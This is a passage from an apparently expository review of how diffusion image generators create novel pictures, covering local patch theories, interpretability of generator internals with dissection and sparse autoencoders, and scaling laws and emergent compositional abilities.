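This happens because the neighbourhood shrinks to less than about five pixels wide late in generation, so each part of the picture becomes a sleeve or a trouser leg without any influence from parts further away. A garment can therefore end up with the wrong number of legs even though every small area is consistent with the training data.

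This is one of the few cases where researchers can fully explain a well-known fault of image generators and predict which noise samples will trigger it. However, they have shown this only for images of clothes made by small convolutional networks. Large generators use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture, so the extra fingers in their images may have a different cause.

### Networks with attention

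Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on a publicly available U-Net with attention layers, which someone else had trained on CIFAR-10. They reused the neighbourhood sizes from their ResNet without recalibrating them. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Attention violates the theory's main assumption, so this is a substantial success, but it leaves a good deal unexplained.

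The network's images fell into three rough groups. Some were incoherent and closely resembled the formula's mosaic, while others were coherent but looked little like it. The largest group resembled the mosaic but contained a recognisable object, often with a clearer outline and a smoother background. Attention seems to turn the patchwork into an object, but Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how it does so.

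Niedoba and colleagues studied a wider range of designs, comparing four CIFAR-10 models, two of them based on transformers, with the ideal denoiser. All four closely matched it when the noise was very strong or very weak. At intermediate noise levels, they differed from it in similar ways, despite large differences in design and training.

They then built their own denoiser, which cleaned overlapping patches separately and averaged the results. From the same noise, it produced pictures similar in structure to those of the trained networks. For one noise sample, both the patch method and a network trained on faces produced a brown-haired person against a blue background. But the patch method's faces were visibly worse, because small errors in the middle of the process grew in later steps. On a scale designed to detect copied images, the patch method's CIFAR-10 pictures had an average similarity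 of 0.55 to the networks' pictures, compared with 0.34 for the ideal denoiser's.

These results are hard to explain by convolution. A transformer can connect any part of a picture with any other from its first layer. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the diffusion transformer has no explicit spatial bias and has to learn all spatial structure from data. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that these models show none of the wave-like patterns seen in U-Nets. If transformers still rely mostly on nearby pixels, something other than their design must be responsible.

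### Does locality come from the data?

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025), Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue that diffusion models learn to rely on nearby pixels because of patterns in their training pictures. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to have similar colours, so they are the best guide to what a pixel's value would be without noise. Any network that learns to denoise well should therefore learn to use them, whatever its design.

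They made this argument precise with the Wiener filter, the best possible denoiser that only multiplies and adds pixel values. The filter splits a picture into patterns that vary independently across the training set and keeps a fraction of each:

fraction kept = (variance of the pattern) ÷ (variance of the pattern + variance of the noise)

A pattern that varies nine times as much as the noise keeps 90% of its strength, while one that varies a ninth as much as the noise keeps 10%. In photographs the strongest patterns are broad areas of light and dark, so the filter averages over a wide area when the noise is high. As the noise falls, the filter keeps finer patterns and the area shrinks towards a single pixel. The filter therefore explains the schedule that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure, and it can be calculated from the training data alone.

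The team trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on CIFAR-10, and both learned to rely on roughly the same areas of the image as the filter. On centred faces, the areas were not simple squares, because the estimate for a pixel near one eye also depended on pixels around the other eye. The colours of a person's two eyes are correlated.

They also tested the idea by adding a faint letter W, in one random colour per picture, to every photograph in CIFAR-10 and training a new U-Net on the result. At low noise, the network's estimates now depended on pixels along the W, including distant ones. The network's design had not changed, so the new pattern must have come from the data. This is strong evidence that convolution does not force a network to be local, at least when the network's neighbourhood can cover the whole picture.

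Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the measured square patches with areas calculated from the data, and compared several formulas with a trained U-Net. They used a version of r² that falls below zero when a prediction is worse than a flat picture of the average value. These are their averages over 128 samples:

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
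| Square patches, as in the local theory | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Areas calculated from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second network with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The new formula beats the older ones, but the low score for square patches is surprising. Kamb and Ganguli reported 0.90 to 0.95 for their own networks on CIFAR-10, while Lukoianov and colleagues got 0.30 for the same theory. Kamb and Ganguli left out normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations, because these can carry information across the whole picture. Lukoianov and colleagues used a standard diffusion U-Net and removed only its attention layers. The studies also used different numbers of denoising steps and averaged differently, and neither paper isolates the cause of the gap. The theory's accuracy may therefore depend heavily on using networks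 that fit its assumptions.

The last row of the table gives a benchmark for good prediction, obtained by training the same network again from a different random start. This predicts the output much better than any formula does, and the gap is very large on MNIST (0.97 against 0.49). The networks have evidently learned something in common that the formulas leave out.

The scores for faces can also be misleading. The square-patch formula reached an r² of 0.80 on CelebA-HQ even though, by the team's account, it erased eyes and blurred facial features. Large areas such as hair and background make up most of the pixels, so a prediction can get a high r² and still miss the details that make a face recognisable. An r² of 0.80 or even 0.90 might be useless to someone who wants to know whether a model will draw a particular person.

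### Same faces, different networks

Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither locality nor the statistics of the data can explain novelty. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started them from the same noise. The networks differed in small details, such as the number of pooling layers. These layers shrink the picture inside the network, so each output pixel depends on a wider area.

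The network mostly reproduced training faces when it had four pooling layers, made new and fairly realistic faces with three, the usual number, and made distorted ones with two. The training data were the same each time, so data statistics alone cannot explain the difference.

The case against locality is weaker. Four pooling layers let the network use information from a very large area of the picture, so it should be able to copy training images, as Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts. Two layers restrict that area, which should produce a disjointed mosaic. Levine and Weiss also changed how the network treats the picture's edges, and the content of the samples then no longer depended on position, but Kamb and Ganguli had already predicted and observed that effect. The best evidence against locality comes from a network with three pooling layers but fewer channels (filters in each layer).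 Its neighbourhoods were as large as the standard network's, but its faces lost their sharpness.

Training time may also have affected the results. Levine and Weiss trained every network for 500 passes through the data, and other experiments have shown that larger networks begin to copy sooner. The network with four pooling layers might have made new faces if they had stopped training it earlier. They also acknowledge that their data set was small, which made copying easier to observe but limited the quality of new faces.

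Their mathematical results support the more moderate conclusion that a network's design limits which properties of the data it can reproduce. A linear denoiser, for example, can learn only the average picture and the correlations between pairs of pixels. If two training sets match on both, it will generate the same range of pictures from each, even if the sets differ in other ways. A network that compresses each picture into h numbers can produce only pictures that h numbers can describe. In a test on the 1,000 faces, simple networks with h = 1,000 copied their training data, while those with h = 500 or 100 made new but less detailed pictures.

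There is less disagreement between the papers than their titles suggest. In the revised summary of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that design affects the quality of the output, but they say its main role is to capture patterns already in the data. The W experiment shows where a capable network's local behaviour comes from, and the pooling experiment shows that some networks are not suited to using it. A forecast would need to account for both the data and the network's design, and researchers don't yet have a rule for doing this with an ordinary U-Net.

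### How far this is from a large generator

Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet has roughly 3.5 million parameters, judging by the layers they describe, whereas the denoisers in large text-to-image models have hundreds of millions or more. Kamb and Ganguli's pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, and a 512 × 512 picture has 256 times as many pixels. The faces that Niedoba, Lukoianov and their colleagues used are 64 × 64, which is not much closer to that size.

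Stable Diffusion also works on compressed pictures, so a theory about patches of pixels does not directly apply to it. The local formula could in principle work on the compressed numbers, but Kamb and Ganguli tested it only on models without compression.

The formula requires more computation as the training set grows. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs with 1,024 positions each, or about 51 million patches, and the full equivariant formula compares each pixel's neighbourhood with all of them at every step. Class labels reduce this number by limiting the formula to pictures with the right label. A billion pictures compressed to 64 × 64 positions would have about 4 trillion patches. Researchers could approximate the sum by looking only for the closest matches, as Niedoba and colleagues did, but they would still need the training data. Outsiders do not have this data for most commercial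 products, so they could not use the formula to predict what those products will make.

Text prompts are a more basic obstacle. The tests described so far used class labels or no instructions. A prompt such as "an astronaut playing chess with a heron" may match no caption in the training set, and then the formula has nothing to average. To predict the image, a theory has to specify how the model combines what it learned from pictures of astronauts, chess and herons.

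*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* extends the idea of locality to models that follow instructions. It tests whether a model can draw more objects than any training picture contained, using CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple solid shapes. The models succeeded in some set-ups and failed in others, which suggests they only sometimes learn to treat a scene as a combination of separate objects.

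## What have researchers found inside image generators?

The patch theories predict a small network's pictures from its training data. Other researchers start with a trained generator, record its activations while it makes a picture, and try to work out what they represent. This method doesn't require the training data, and it works on models that people use, such as Stable Diffusion. Since 2018, researchers have used it to find thousands of features that match something a person can name, and some of these control what appears in the picture.

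### Switching off the trees

The early work was on GANs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators that had learned to draw churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes. Each layer of such a generator produces a stack of small maps (512 of them in layer 4), and the researchers called each map a unit. They wanted to know whether any unit was active wherever a certain kind of object appeared. A separate network outlined the objects in the generated pictures, and the researchers compared each unit's active area with those outlines, using a ratio called intersection over union, or IoU:

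IoU = (area covered by both) ÷ (area covered by at least one)

IoU ranges from 0, when the two areas do not overlap, to 1, when they coincide exactly. Two equal areas that overlap by half have an IoU of only 1/3, so a score that looks moderate can reflect a fair match. One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables of different colours and materials, seen from different viewpoints, with an IoU of 0.34. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and the late layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

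A unit that is active wherever there is a tree might not cause the generator to draw it. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced groups of units to zero. In the church scenes, the trees shrank or vanished while the buildings stayed. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units could remove most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20, but could only shrink tables and chairs. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suspect that how easily an object can be removed depends on how varied the training photographs were, since nearly every conference room has chairs and nearly every bedroom has a window.

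They also did the reverse, forcing 20 door units to a typical "door" value at one spot in a church scene. A door appeared when the spot was on a building, and its size, material and style suited the wall. Nothing happened when the spot was in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppress the signal there, but the researchers listed how they do so as an open question. Knowing which units draw doors was therefore not enough to predict whether a door would appear.

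Researchers could repair some flaws in generated images without knowing why they arose. By looking at pictures for about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units in the generator that were most active in images with obvious flaws. After the researchers switched these units off, human judges found the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72% of the time, compared with 50% when the researchers switched off 20 units at random.

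### Attention maps and editable directions

Diffusion models that take prompts offer another place to look, the cross-attention layers that bring in the words. At each place i in the picture, such a layer gives every word j a weight:

weight of word j at place i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ [the sum of the same expression over all words]

Here qᵢ is a list of d numbers computed from the picture at position i, and kⱼ is a list of the same length computed from word j. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The layer then mixes information from the words in proportion to their weights.

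Collecting one word's weights across all places in the picture gives a map of where that word had influence. In 2022, Tang and colleagues used these layers to make such maps for Stable Diffusion, with a method called DAAM. Tinaz and colleagues list DAAM among several lines of work on interpreting these models, and note that others have edited pictures by changing the attention maps. A map for "dog" can indicate which part of the picture the word affected, but not how the model drew the dog or where it got the things that the prompt never mentioned.

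Other teams looked at the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it has 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. Kwon and colleagues (2023) found that these activations contain directions with a consistent meaning, so that a simple addition edits the picture:

new activations = old activations + β × direction

The number β sets the strength. If a direction corresponds to smiling, a larger β should produce a broader smile. Park and colleagues found such directions without any labels, by calculating which small changes to the noisy picture most affected the bottleneck activations. Someone still has to look at the results to name each direction. Tinaz and colleagues object that most of these methods are designed for particular edits and give no overall view of what a model represents.

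### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders search for thousands of directions at once. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. It can do this if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions from recorded activations. In the version that Tinaz and colleagues used, it does so in two steps:

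z = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b)))

x̂ = Dz + b

The input x is a list of 1,280 numbers representing the change that one block of the network makes at one position in the picture. E and D are tables of adjustable numbers, and b is an adjustable offset. E computes a score for each of 5,120 features. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the k highest scores, where k is 10 or 20 in this study. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of at most 20 directions, plus the offset.

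Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. A second, smaller term in the objective trains features that have stopped activating to reduce the remaining error. The procedure uses no labels such as "dog" or "cartoon", so any match between a feature and a human concept comes from the data.

A toy example shows the autoencoder's appeal and a weakness. Suppose x has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features: "dog" is (1, 0), "cartoon" is (0, 1) and "snow" is (0.6, 0.8). It can use only one feature at a time, E uses the same three directions, and the offset is zero. If x is (3, 4), the scores are 3 for dog, 4 for cartoon and 5 for snow. The autoencoder keeps snow, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces (3, 4) exactly. This way, two numbers can represent three concepts. But the autoencoder would also report snow if the model had produced x by combining a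 dog of strength 3 with a cartoon style of strength 4.

The features come without names, so Tinaz and colleagues labeled them by generating pictures from 40,000 prompts and using other networks to outline and name the objects. A feature received an object's name if the overlap between its active area and the object's outline was more than half of the total area they covered (an IoU above 0.5). They avoided asking a language model to describe what a feature's top pictures had in common, because language models can miscount objects or report ones that are not there.

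### Layout, style and texture

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on four of the eleven prompt-reading blocks in SDXL Turbo, a model that can make a picture in a single step. They chose the four blocks that affected the picture most. They suggest that one block sets the composition, another adds detail and a third fills in colour, texture and style, while the role of the fourth is unclear.

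To measure the effects of the autoencoder's features, the researchers generated a pig and a bunny from the same noise, then added pig features to the bunny and subtracted some of the bunny's own. The result was a blend of the two animals. Across nine kinds of edit, transferring features worked better than transferring individual neurons or whole activations, except for deleting objects, where the object sometimes moved to another spot. But transferring whole activations, which needs no autoencoder, was also highly effective. The block the researchers associate with composition had strong effects when they edited pictures by hand, but their automatic procedure seldom selected its features, so their account of what each block does is still tentative.

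A one-step model cannot show how features develop during denoising, so Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. They then tested their layout maps, which match the most active features to the objects in a prompt, on 5,000 new prompts.

At the first step, bottleneck features predicted the objects' final outlines with an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26. Two areas of equal size with that score would each have about 41% of their area in common. Some overlap would occur by chance, since the subjects of photographs tend to be large and central. The bottleneck's 8 × 8 grid is too coarse for a sharp outline.

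The predictions improved up to the middle step and then levelled off, partly because the "true" outlines used to score them came from software and were often less accurate than the late predictions. Features also became more specific. In one picture of a church, the predicted area at the last step left out the doors and windows, which suggests that other features had come to represent them.

The researchers then changed the features at the bottleneck. To place an object, they added its features in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them everywhere else. They tested this with ten kinds of object in each of the four quarters. To change the style, they added a single feature everywhere, such as one for a cartoon look. They applied each edit during the early, middle or final part of the process.

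| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits counted as successful | Average gain in style score | Overall change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Random placement would put the object in the chosen quarter 25% of the time, so only the early edits clearly worked. Edits made midway mostly left the objects in place and distorted the picture. In one case, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, and a teacup that was already there turned into a book.

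The success rates for style are less informative than the average gain in style score, because any increase in the score counted as a success. The score comes from a separate network that compares pictures with words. By this measure, 78% of the final edits succeeded even though they changed only fine texture. The average gain was about three times as large for middle edits as for early or final ones. The early style edits changed the pictures most, but they rearranged the scene without producing the intended style.

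The placement edits differed in strength as well as timing, with a strength setting of 4,000 early, 400 midway and 1,000 at the end. The researchers also picked the style features at the middle step, then matched them by name to features at the other stages, so poor matches could account for some of the failures. The broad sequence is still credible because the layout also settled by the middle step in the unedited pictures, and Tinaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which coarse structure came first.

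The researchers suspect that the early edits had to be so strong because part of their effect is lost. A U-Net has skip connections, which carry activations from its first half directly to its second half, so information can bypass an edit at the bottleneck. Guidance provides another way around the edit, because the model also makes an estimate with an empty prompt, which the edit did not affect. The researchers did not test this hypothesis by cutting the skip connections.

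Surkov and colleagues ran into a related problem with guidance on the full SDXL model. When they added a feature to both the prompted and the unprompted estimate, the effects worked against each other. Guidance amplifies the difference between the two estimates, and a change made to both largely cancels out of that difference. They solved the problem by adding the feature to one estimate and subtracting it from the other.

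### Following features through time

When each step has a separate autoencoder, a "cartoon" feature at the middle step has no built-in link to any feature at the last step. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder on whole sequences of activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, recorded at six points during the 50 steps. Each feature therefore spans all six points and has its own pattern of change across them.

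The difficulty is that activations change slowly. A simple linear formula, given the activations at one point, accounts for about 67% of the variation at the next. An autoencoder trained on the raw sequences would spend much of its capacity on describing the same content again and again. The team therefore subtracted the predictable part:

residualᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation at point i, and Wᵢ and cᵢ are the formula's fitted parameters. Suppose a tree first appears in the activations at the third of the six points and then persists as the formula predicts. The tree is then present in the raw activations at four points, but in the residuals only at the third.

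This makes the features more useful for identifying when a change happened but less useful for describing the whole state. Compared with an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences, the new one captured more of the variation in the residuals (31% against 18%) but less of that in the activations (47% against 58%). When the researchers switched the prompt partway through generation, they could tell when the switch happened from the few features that changed most.

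The DreamReader toolkit of Prakash and colleagues brings autoencoders, attention analysis, steering and other methods into one framework, so researchers can compare them on the same model. Its first trials gave uneven results. In one, the team used about 1,000 example prompts, with and without glasses, to learn a small adjustment to SDXL Turbo's activations meant to put glasses on anyone. The adjustment worked for Simba, the cartoon lion, in the first half of the U-Net, but it worked best for Jack Sparrow, the film pirate, in the second half. Applying it there lowered the score for how well the Jack Sparrow picture matched its prompt from 0.32 to 0.25. These are only a few prompts, but they suggest that even in one model, the best part of the network to adjust when adding a simple object depends on what else is in the picture.

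In the other trial, the team took a steering direction from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a small network to translate it for the original model. The translation worked in the two examples they show, one of which made a child look sad. If such translations prove reliable, researchers will not have to find steering directions again for every fine-tuned copy of a model.

Less is known about diffusion transformers. Surkov and colleagues show examples in which features from one layer of FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer, changed its pictures in recognisable ways. Yeung and colleagues report that their own features were also well localised in time in a diffusion transformer. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts to appear whatever the model's design, because they attribute the concepts mainly to the denoising task. They also expect less leakage in diffusion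 transformers, because they attribute leakage to the U-Net's skip connections.

All of these experiments used still images. In a video generator, researchers would have to follow a feature across frames as well as steps. They would need a different labelling method for a voice generator, because audio has no objects to outline.

### A claim to have found circuits

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one part of a computation, and finding one would explain more than naming a feature. In the preprint *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, Roy (2025) claims to have found circuits in a 262-million-parameter model built for the study and trained on small pictures of faces. Roy's main claim is that real faces require more complex circuits than artificial faces do.

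Roy's repeat runs do not support this. Over five random starts, the ratio of complexity between the two kinds of face averaged 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.10), where 1 means no difference. Roy concedes in the preprint that the difference is not robust, but still presents it as a finding in the abstract.

Roy's other main claim is that eight attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, have separate jobs such as detecting edges or analysing texture. The evidence is mostly about how widely each head spreads its attention and when it is most active. Roy also removed whole groups of layers from the network. Removing the middle group raised the error by 154%, which shows that the model needs those layers but not what any single head computes. Roy acknowledges that finding this out would take experiments on individual heads.

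The preprint also reports inconsistent figures. The abstract gives the largest effect of removing a component as 128%, while the results give 154%, and the entropy of the texture head is 4.16 in one place and 3.09 in another. The preprint also describes Stable Diffusion as lacking explicit attention, although the model uses cross-attention to follow prompts. An independent team would have to reproduce the heads' supposed functions before anyone could rely on them, and even then the results would cover only one small model of faces.

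### What a named feature leaves out

Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe what each of 512 units in a living-room generator responded to. At least half the descriptions agreed for 201 of the units. The researchers' software gave high-confidence labels to 154 of those 201, and raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. Labels therefore tend to be right where a unit has an obvious meaning, but fewer than half the descriptions agreed for the other 311 units in this generator.

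In one failure, people who saw the 20 pictures in which a unit was most active called it "sofa". The software checked 1,000 pictures and called it "ceiling", because the unit was often active on ceilings too. In another, a unit responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the software had no label for.

Sparse autoencoders can also produce features that may reflect the autoencoder more than the generator. Tinaz and colleagues found some that were active only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that an autoencoder that must use a fixed number of features includes these when there aren't enough meaningful ones.

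The autoencoder also fails to capture much of the activity. With the prompt switched on, the features in the study explained between 37% and 65% of the variation in activations, depending on the block, the step and the number of features allowed. Nobody knows what the rest contains. It could be unimportant, or it could include the details that make a face look like a particular person.

The sharpest criticism of sparse autoencoders comes from research on language models, where they have been used longer. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They argue that a feature can be easy to name, or useful for control, without being part of the computation the model normally performs. They cite experiments by Heap and colleagues on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In several settings,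 sparse autoencoders scored about as well for interpretability on these models as on trained ones. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

This objection is weaker against interventions, because a generator with random weights draws no dogs that an edit could move. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from work by Makelov and colleagues, in which a successful edit led to a wrong explanation of the mechanism. The edited direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could drive the output but was normally inactive. Changing both together sent the signal along a route that the model did not otherwise use.

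Editing part of a model's internal activity can change the image by a route that the model does not normally use, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that this part normally controls the result. The early layout edits in Stable Diffusion might have worked this way, because they were very strong. Researchers can also make the opposite error. If a model has two routes to the same result, switching off one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

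Critics also question whether the autoencoder is worth using. When researchers tried to control which language a language model answered in, a direction taken directly from the activations scored 84.5 and one built from sparse features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods acted on different layers, so the sparse features may not be the cause of the gap. In Surkov and colleagues' image edits, the sparse features did better, but not by enough to make the simple method obsolete.

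Defenders of autoencoders reply that these comparisons overlook the method's main use. Researchers who take a direction straight from the activations must already know which concept to look for. An autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to test, and the same set of features can be used to study many questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this argument for using autoencoders in exploration, and they agree that features can be useful for control even if the explanation of how they work is wrong. They recommend edits that preserve the part of the activations that the autoencoder does not capture, so that reconstruction errors do not distort the result. Surkov and colleagues edited pictures this way, as did Tinaz and colleagues.

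Researchers can use features to identify some of what happens inside Stable Diffusion, and they can use some of those features to control its output. In a small model that learned clock arithmetic, by contrast, they could follow the whole calculation from input to output. To do the same for a generated photograph, they would have to show how one feature leads to the next and what stops the model from putting a door in the sky.

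### What outsiders cannot examine

Each of these methods requires reading a model's activations, and most of the experiments also changed them. Researchers need a copy of the model to do either. A company that sells pictures through a website or a programming interface sends back just the finished picture. Outsiders can therefore study the model's behaviour, but only the company's own staff can study how the model produces the picture.

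Surkov and colleagues could compare a picture of a pig with one of a bunny because both started from the same noise. Users cannot make this comparison in a product that does not let them set the seed, which determines the starting noise. If they change one word of a prompt, they cannot tell how much of the difference in the picture comes from the word and how much from new noise. Averaging over many pictures helps show the word's general effect, but it cannot explain an individual picture.

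Outsiders also can't assume that findings from open models apply to closed ones. Features from SDXL Turbo also worked in the full SDXL model, but the two are closely related, because Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL trained to make pictures in one to four steps. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the generators in the leading chatbots are that closely related to any open model. If one of these products keeps drawing the same flaw, a user can collect examples and report it. Only someone who has the model can find the units responsible, as Bau and colleagues did when they identified 20 in ten minutes.

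## Can developers foresee what a new model will be able to make?

Researchers can examine a generator's features only after someone has trained it. A company planning a new model would like to know, before paying for the training, how good the model's pictures will be and what they will be able to show. Developers can forecast average quality fairly well, but particular abilities are much harder to foresee, and ordinary tests can miss some of them even in a finished model.

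### Forecasting the average error

A scaling law is a curve that relates a model's error to the resources that go into training it. Researchers train several small models, fit the curve to their errors and extend it to a larger model. A common form is

L(C) = A ÷ Cᵃ + F

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and L is the loss, the average denoising error that training minimises. A and a are fitted numbers, and F is a floor that no amount of computation can lower. Diffusion models have a floor because even a perfect denoiser can only predict the average of the clean pictures that could have produced a noisy one.

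In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Luma AI trained six text-to-image diffusion transformers with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. They excluded the smallest as an outlier and fitted a curve relating loss to computation, with constants A = 1.2, a = 0.014 and F = 0.005. The curve gives a loss of about 0.656 after 10¹⁹ operations and 0.596 after 10²², so a thousand times as much computation lowers the loss by only 9%.

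The fitted curve is good enough to forecast the next model's loss, but not the floor, which is the lowest loss that scaling could reach. Including the smallest model in the fit raised the estimated floor from 0.005 to 0.387, yet the two curves differ by at most about 0.002 within the tested range and by less than half a percent at ten times the largest budget. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating the floor separately from the fit.

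A small percentage error can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) includes a test on an image model with 1.07 billion parameters, larger than the models used to fit the curve. The predicted loss was 0.6414 and the actual loss was 0.6340, an error of 1.2%. But the fitted curve has a floor of 0.6183, below which training cannot reduce the loss. The predicted loss was 0.023 above that floor and the actual loss was 0.016 above it, so the forecast overestimated the reducible part of the loss by almost half.

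Scaling laws are still useful for planning. Chickering and colleagues found that a fixed amount of computing power is best used by training on about 200 image tokens (small patches of a compressed picture) per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. Their largest model therefore needed to see about 385 million pictures, counting repeats. Training a smaller model on twice the recommended amount of data raised the loss by less than 0.5%, while training on too little data seriously harmed performance.

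### What the average leaves out

Chickering and colleagues point out that a lower loss does not guarantee better pictures, so they also scored the generated pictures. These scores followed predictable curves too. But the best balance between model size and data depended on the score, so a developer who can forecast each score still has to decide which one matters. The best balance was about 153 tokens per parameter for a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, 182 for FID (a widely used statistical distance between generated and real pictures) and 294 for another such distance.

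All of these scores are averages, so they barely change when a model gains a rare ability. If one training picture in 100,000 shows a certain politician, and the model learns to draw him well enough to halve its error on those pictures, its average loss falls by 0.0005%. In one of the Luma runs, random variation between batches was four to seven times as large as the model's entire improvement over 10,000 steps.

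A method from October 2026 forecasts quality and copying together. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measure how much a generated picture reveals about which model made it, which they call model information. A single picture is enough to identify the model if two models have each memorised a different set of photographs, but it reveals almost nothing if both have learned the same general regularities. The team estimates model information by comparing the scores (the denoising directions) of several models trained on different data.

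Model information stays high while models copy their training pictures, drops when the training set reaches around a critical size, and then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pictures. The critical size is larger for larger models. The researchers derived the shape of this curve from a simple case they could solve exactly, then fitted it to three sizes of model, each trained on sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the fitted curve to forecast the results for a larger model, with 83 million parameters, trained on 250,000 pictures.

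The measured model information was within 7% of the forecast, and the FID was within 15%. The model also made no copies, as predicted, although that was the easiest of the three forecasts because the training set was well above the critical size. The forecasts were also close on a harder test, which was to predict the share of the larger model's outputs that would be copies across all the smaller training sets.

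This does forecast a model's behaviour, but only for a small model that takes no prompts. The method also requires several models of each size, and Pai and colleagues leave its use on the largest generators to future work. More data does not always help. Just after copying stopped, the pictures became blurred and the FID got worse, before improving again with larger training sets.

### Combining things never seen together

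A model can draw something that appears in none of its training pictures by combining features that do. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied how this ability develops. Each of their pictures showed one circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small, giving eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on four of these: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Then they prompted it to draw the other four.

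By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew shapes and sizes roughly correctly, but it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour, until about the tenth pass. Around the twentieth pass, it began to draw blue shapes that were left out of the training data but differed in only one property from a combination of shape, size and colour it had trained on. Small blue triangles, which differ from every training combination in at least two properties, appeared suddenly around the fortieth pass.

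Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if the size, the colour and the shape are all right. In their simplified model, each of n separate skills has a probability p of being learned at each step, so the probability that the model has learned all of them after t steps is

P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵗ]ⁿ

With p at 5%, the formula gives these results:

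| Steps | One skill | Three skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 1% |
| 60 | 95% | 87% | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

A developer who tested only the ten-skill task at step 20 would conclude that the model could hardly do it, even though the model had already learned most of the parts of the task.

Whether anyone can predict such a jump depends on what they measure. Suppose the model gets shape and size each right 98% of the time but colour only 10% of the time. The average is 69%, which looks like decent progress, but the product of the three rates is below 10%. Someone who tracked colour separately would know what was missing. This works for coloured shapes because the experimenters chose the three properties themselves, but nobody has a complete list of the skills a model needs to draw a convincing photograph of a politician under arrest.

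Models can also fail to combine properties they have learned. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training set were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not reliably fix this and sometimes erased what the model had already learned. The team partly confirmed the order of learning on celebrity photographs, using sex, smiling and hair colour as the properties. One combination left out of the training data appeared earlier than expected, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the data.

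Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models, but they show similar unevenness in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model could give lizards and goldfish unusual colours, but when asked for a panda in a new colour, it tended to change the background or lighting instead. They suspect that its training data contained no pandas in other colours. This explanation fits their experiments, but they could not test it by changing that data.

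### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may be able to make a picture before it responds correctly to a request for it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, but left out small blue ones. They saved copies of each model during training and tested them in three ways. They made an ordinary request, asked for a stronger blue than usual, or added or subtracted the part of the model's internal representation of the request that stood for a colour or size.

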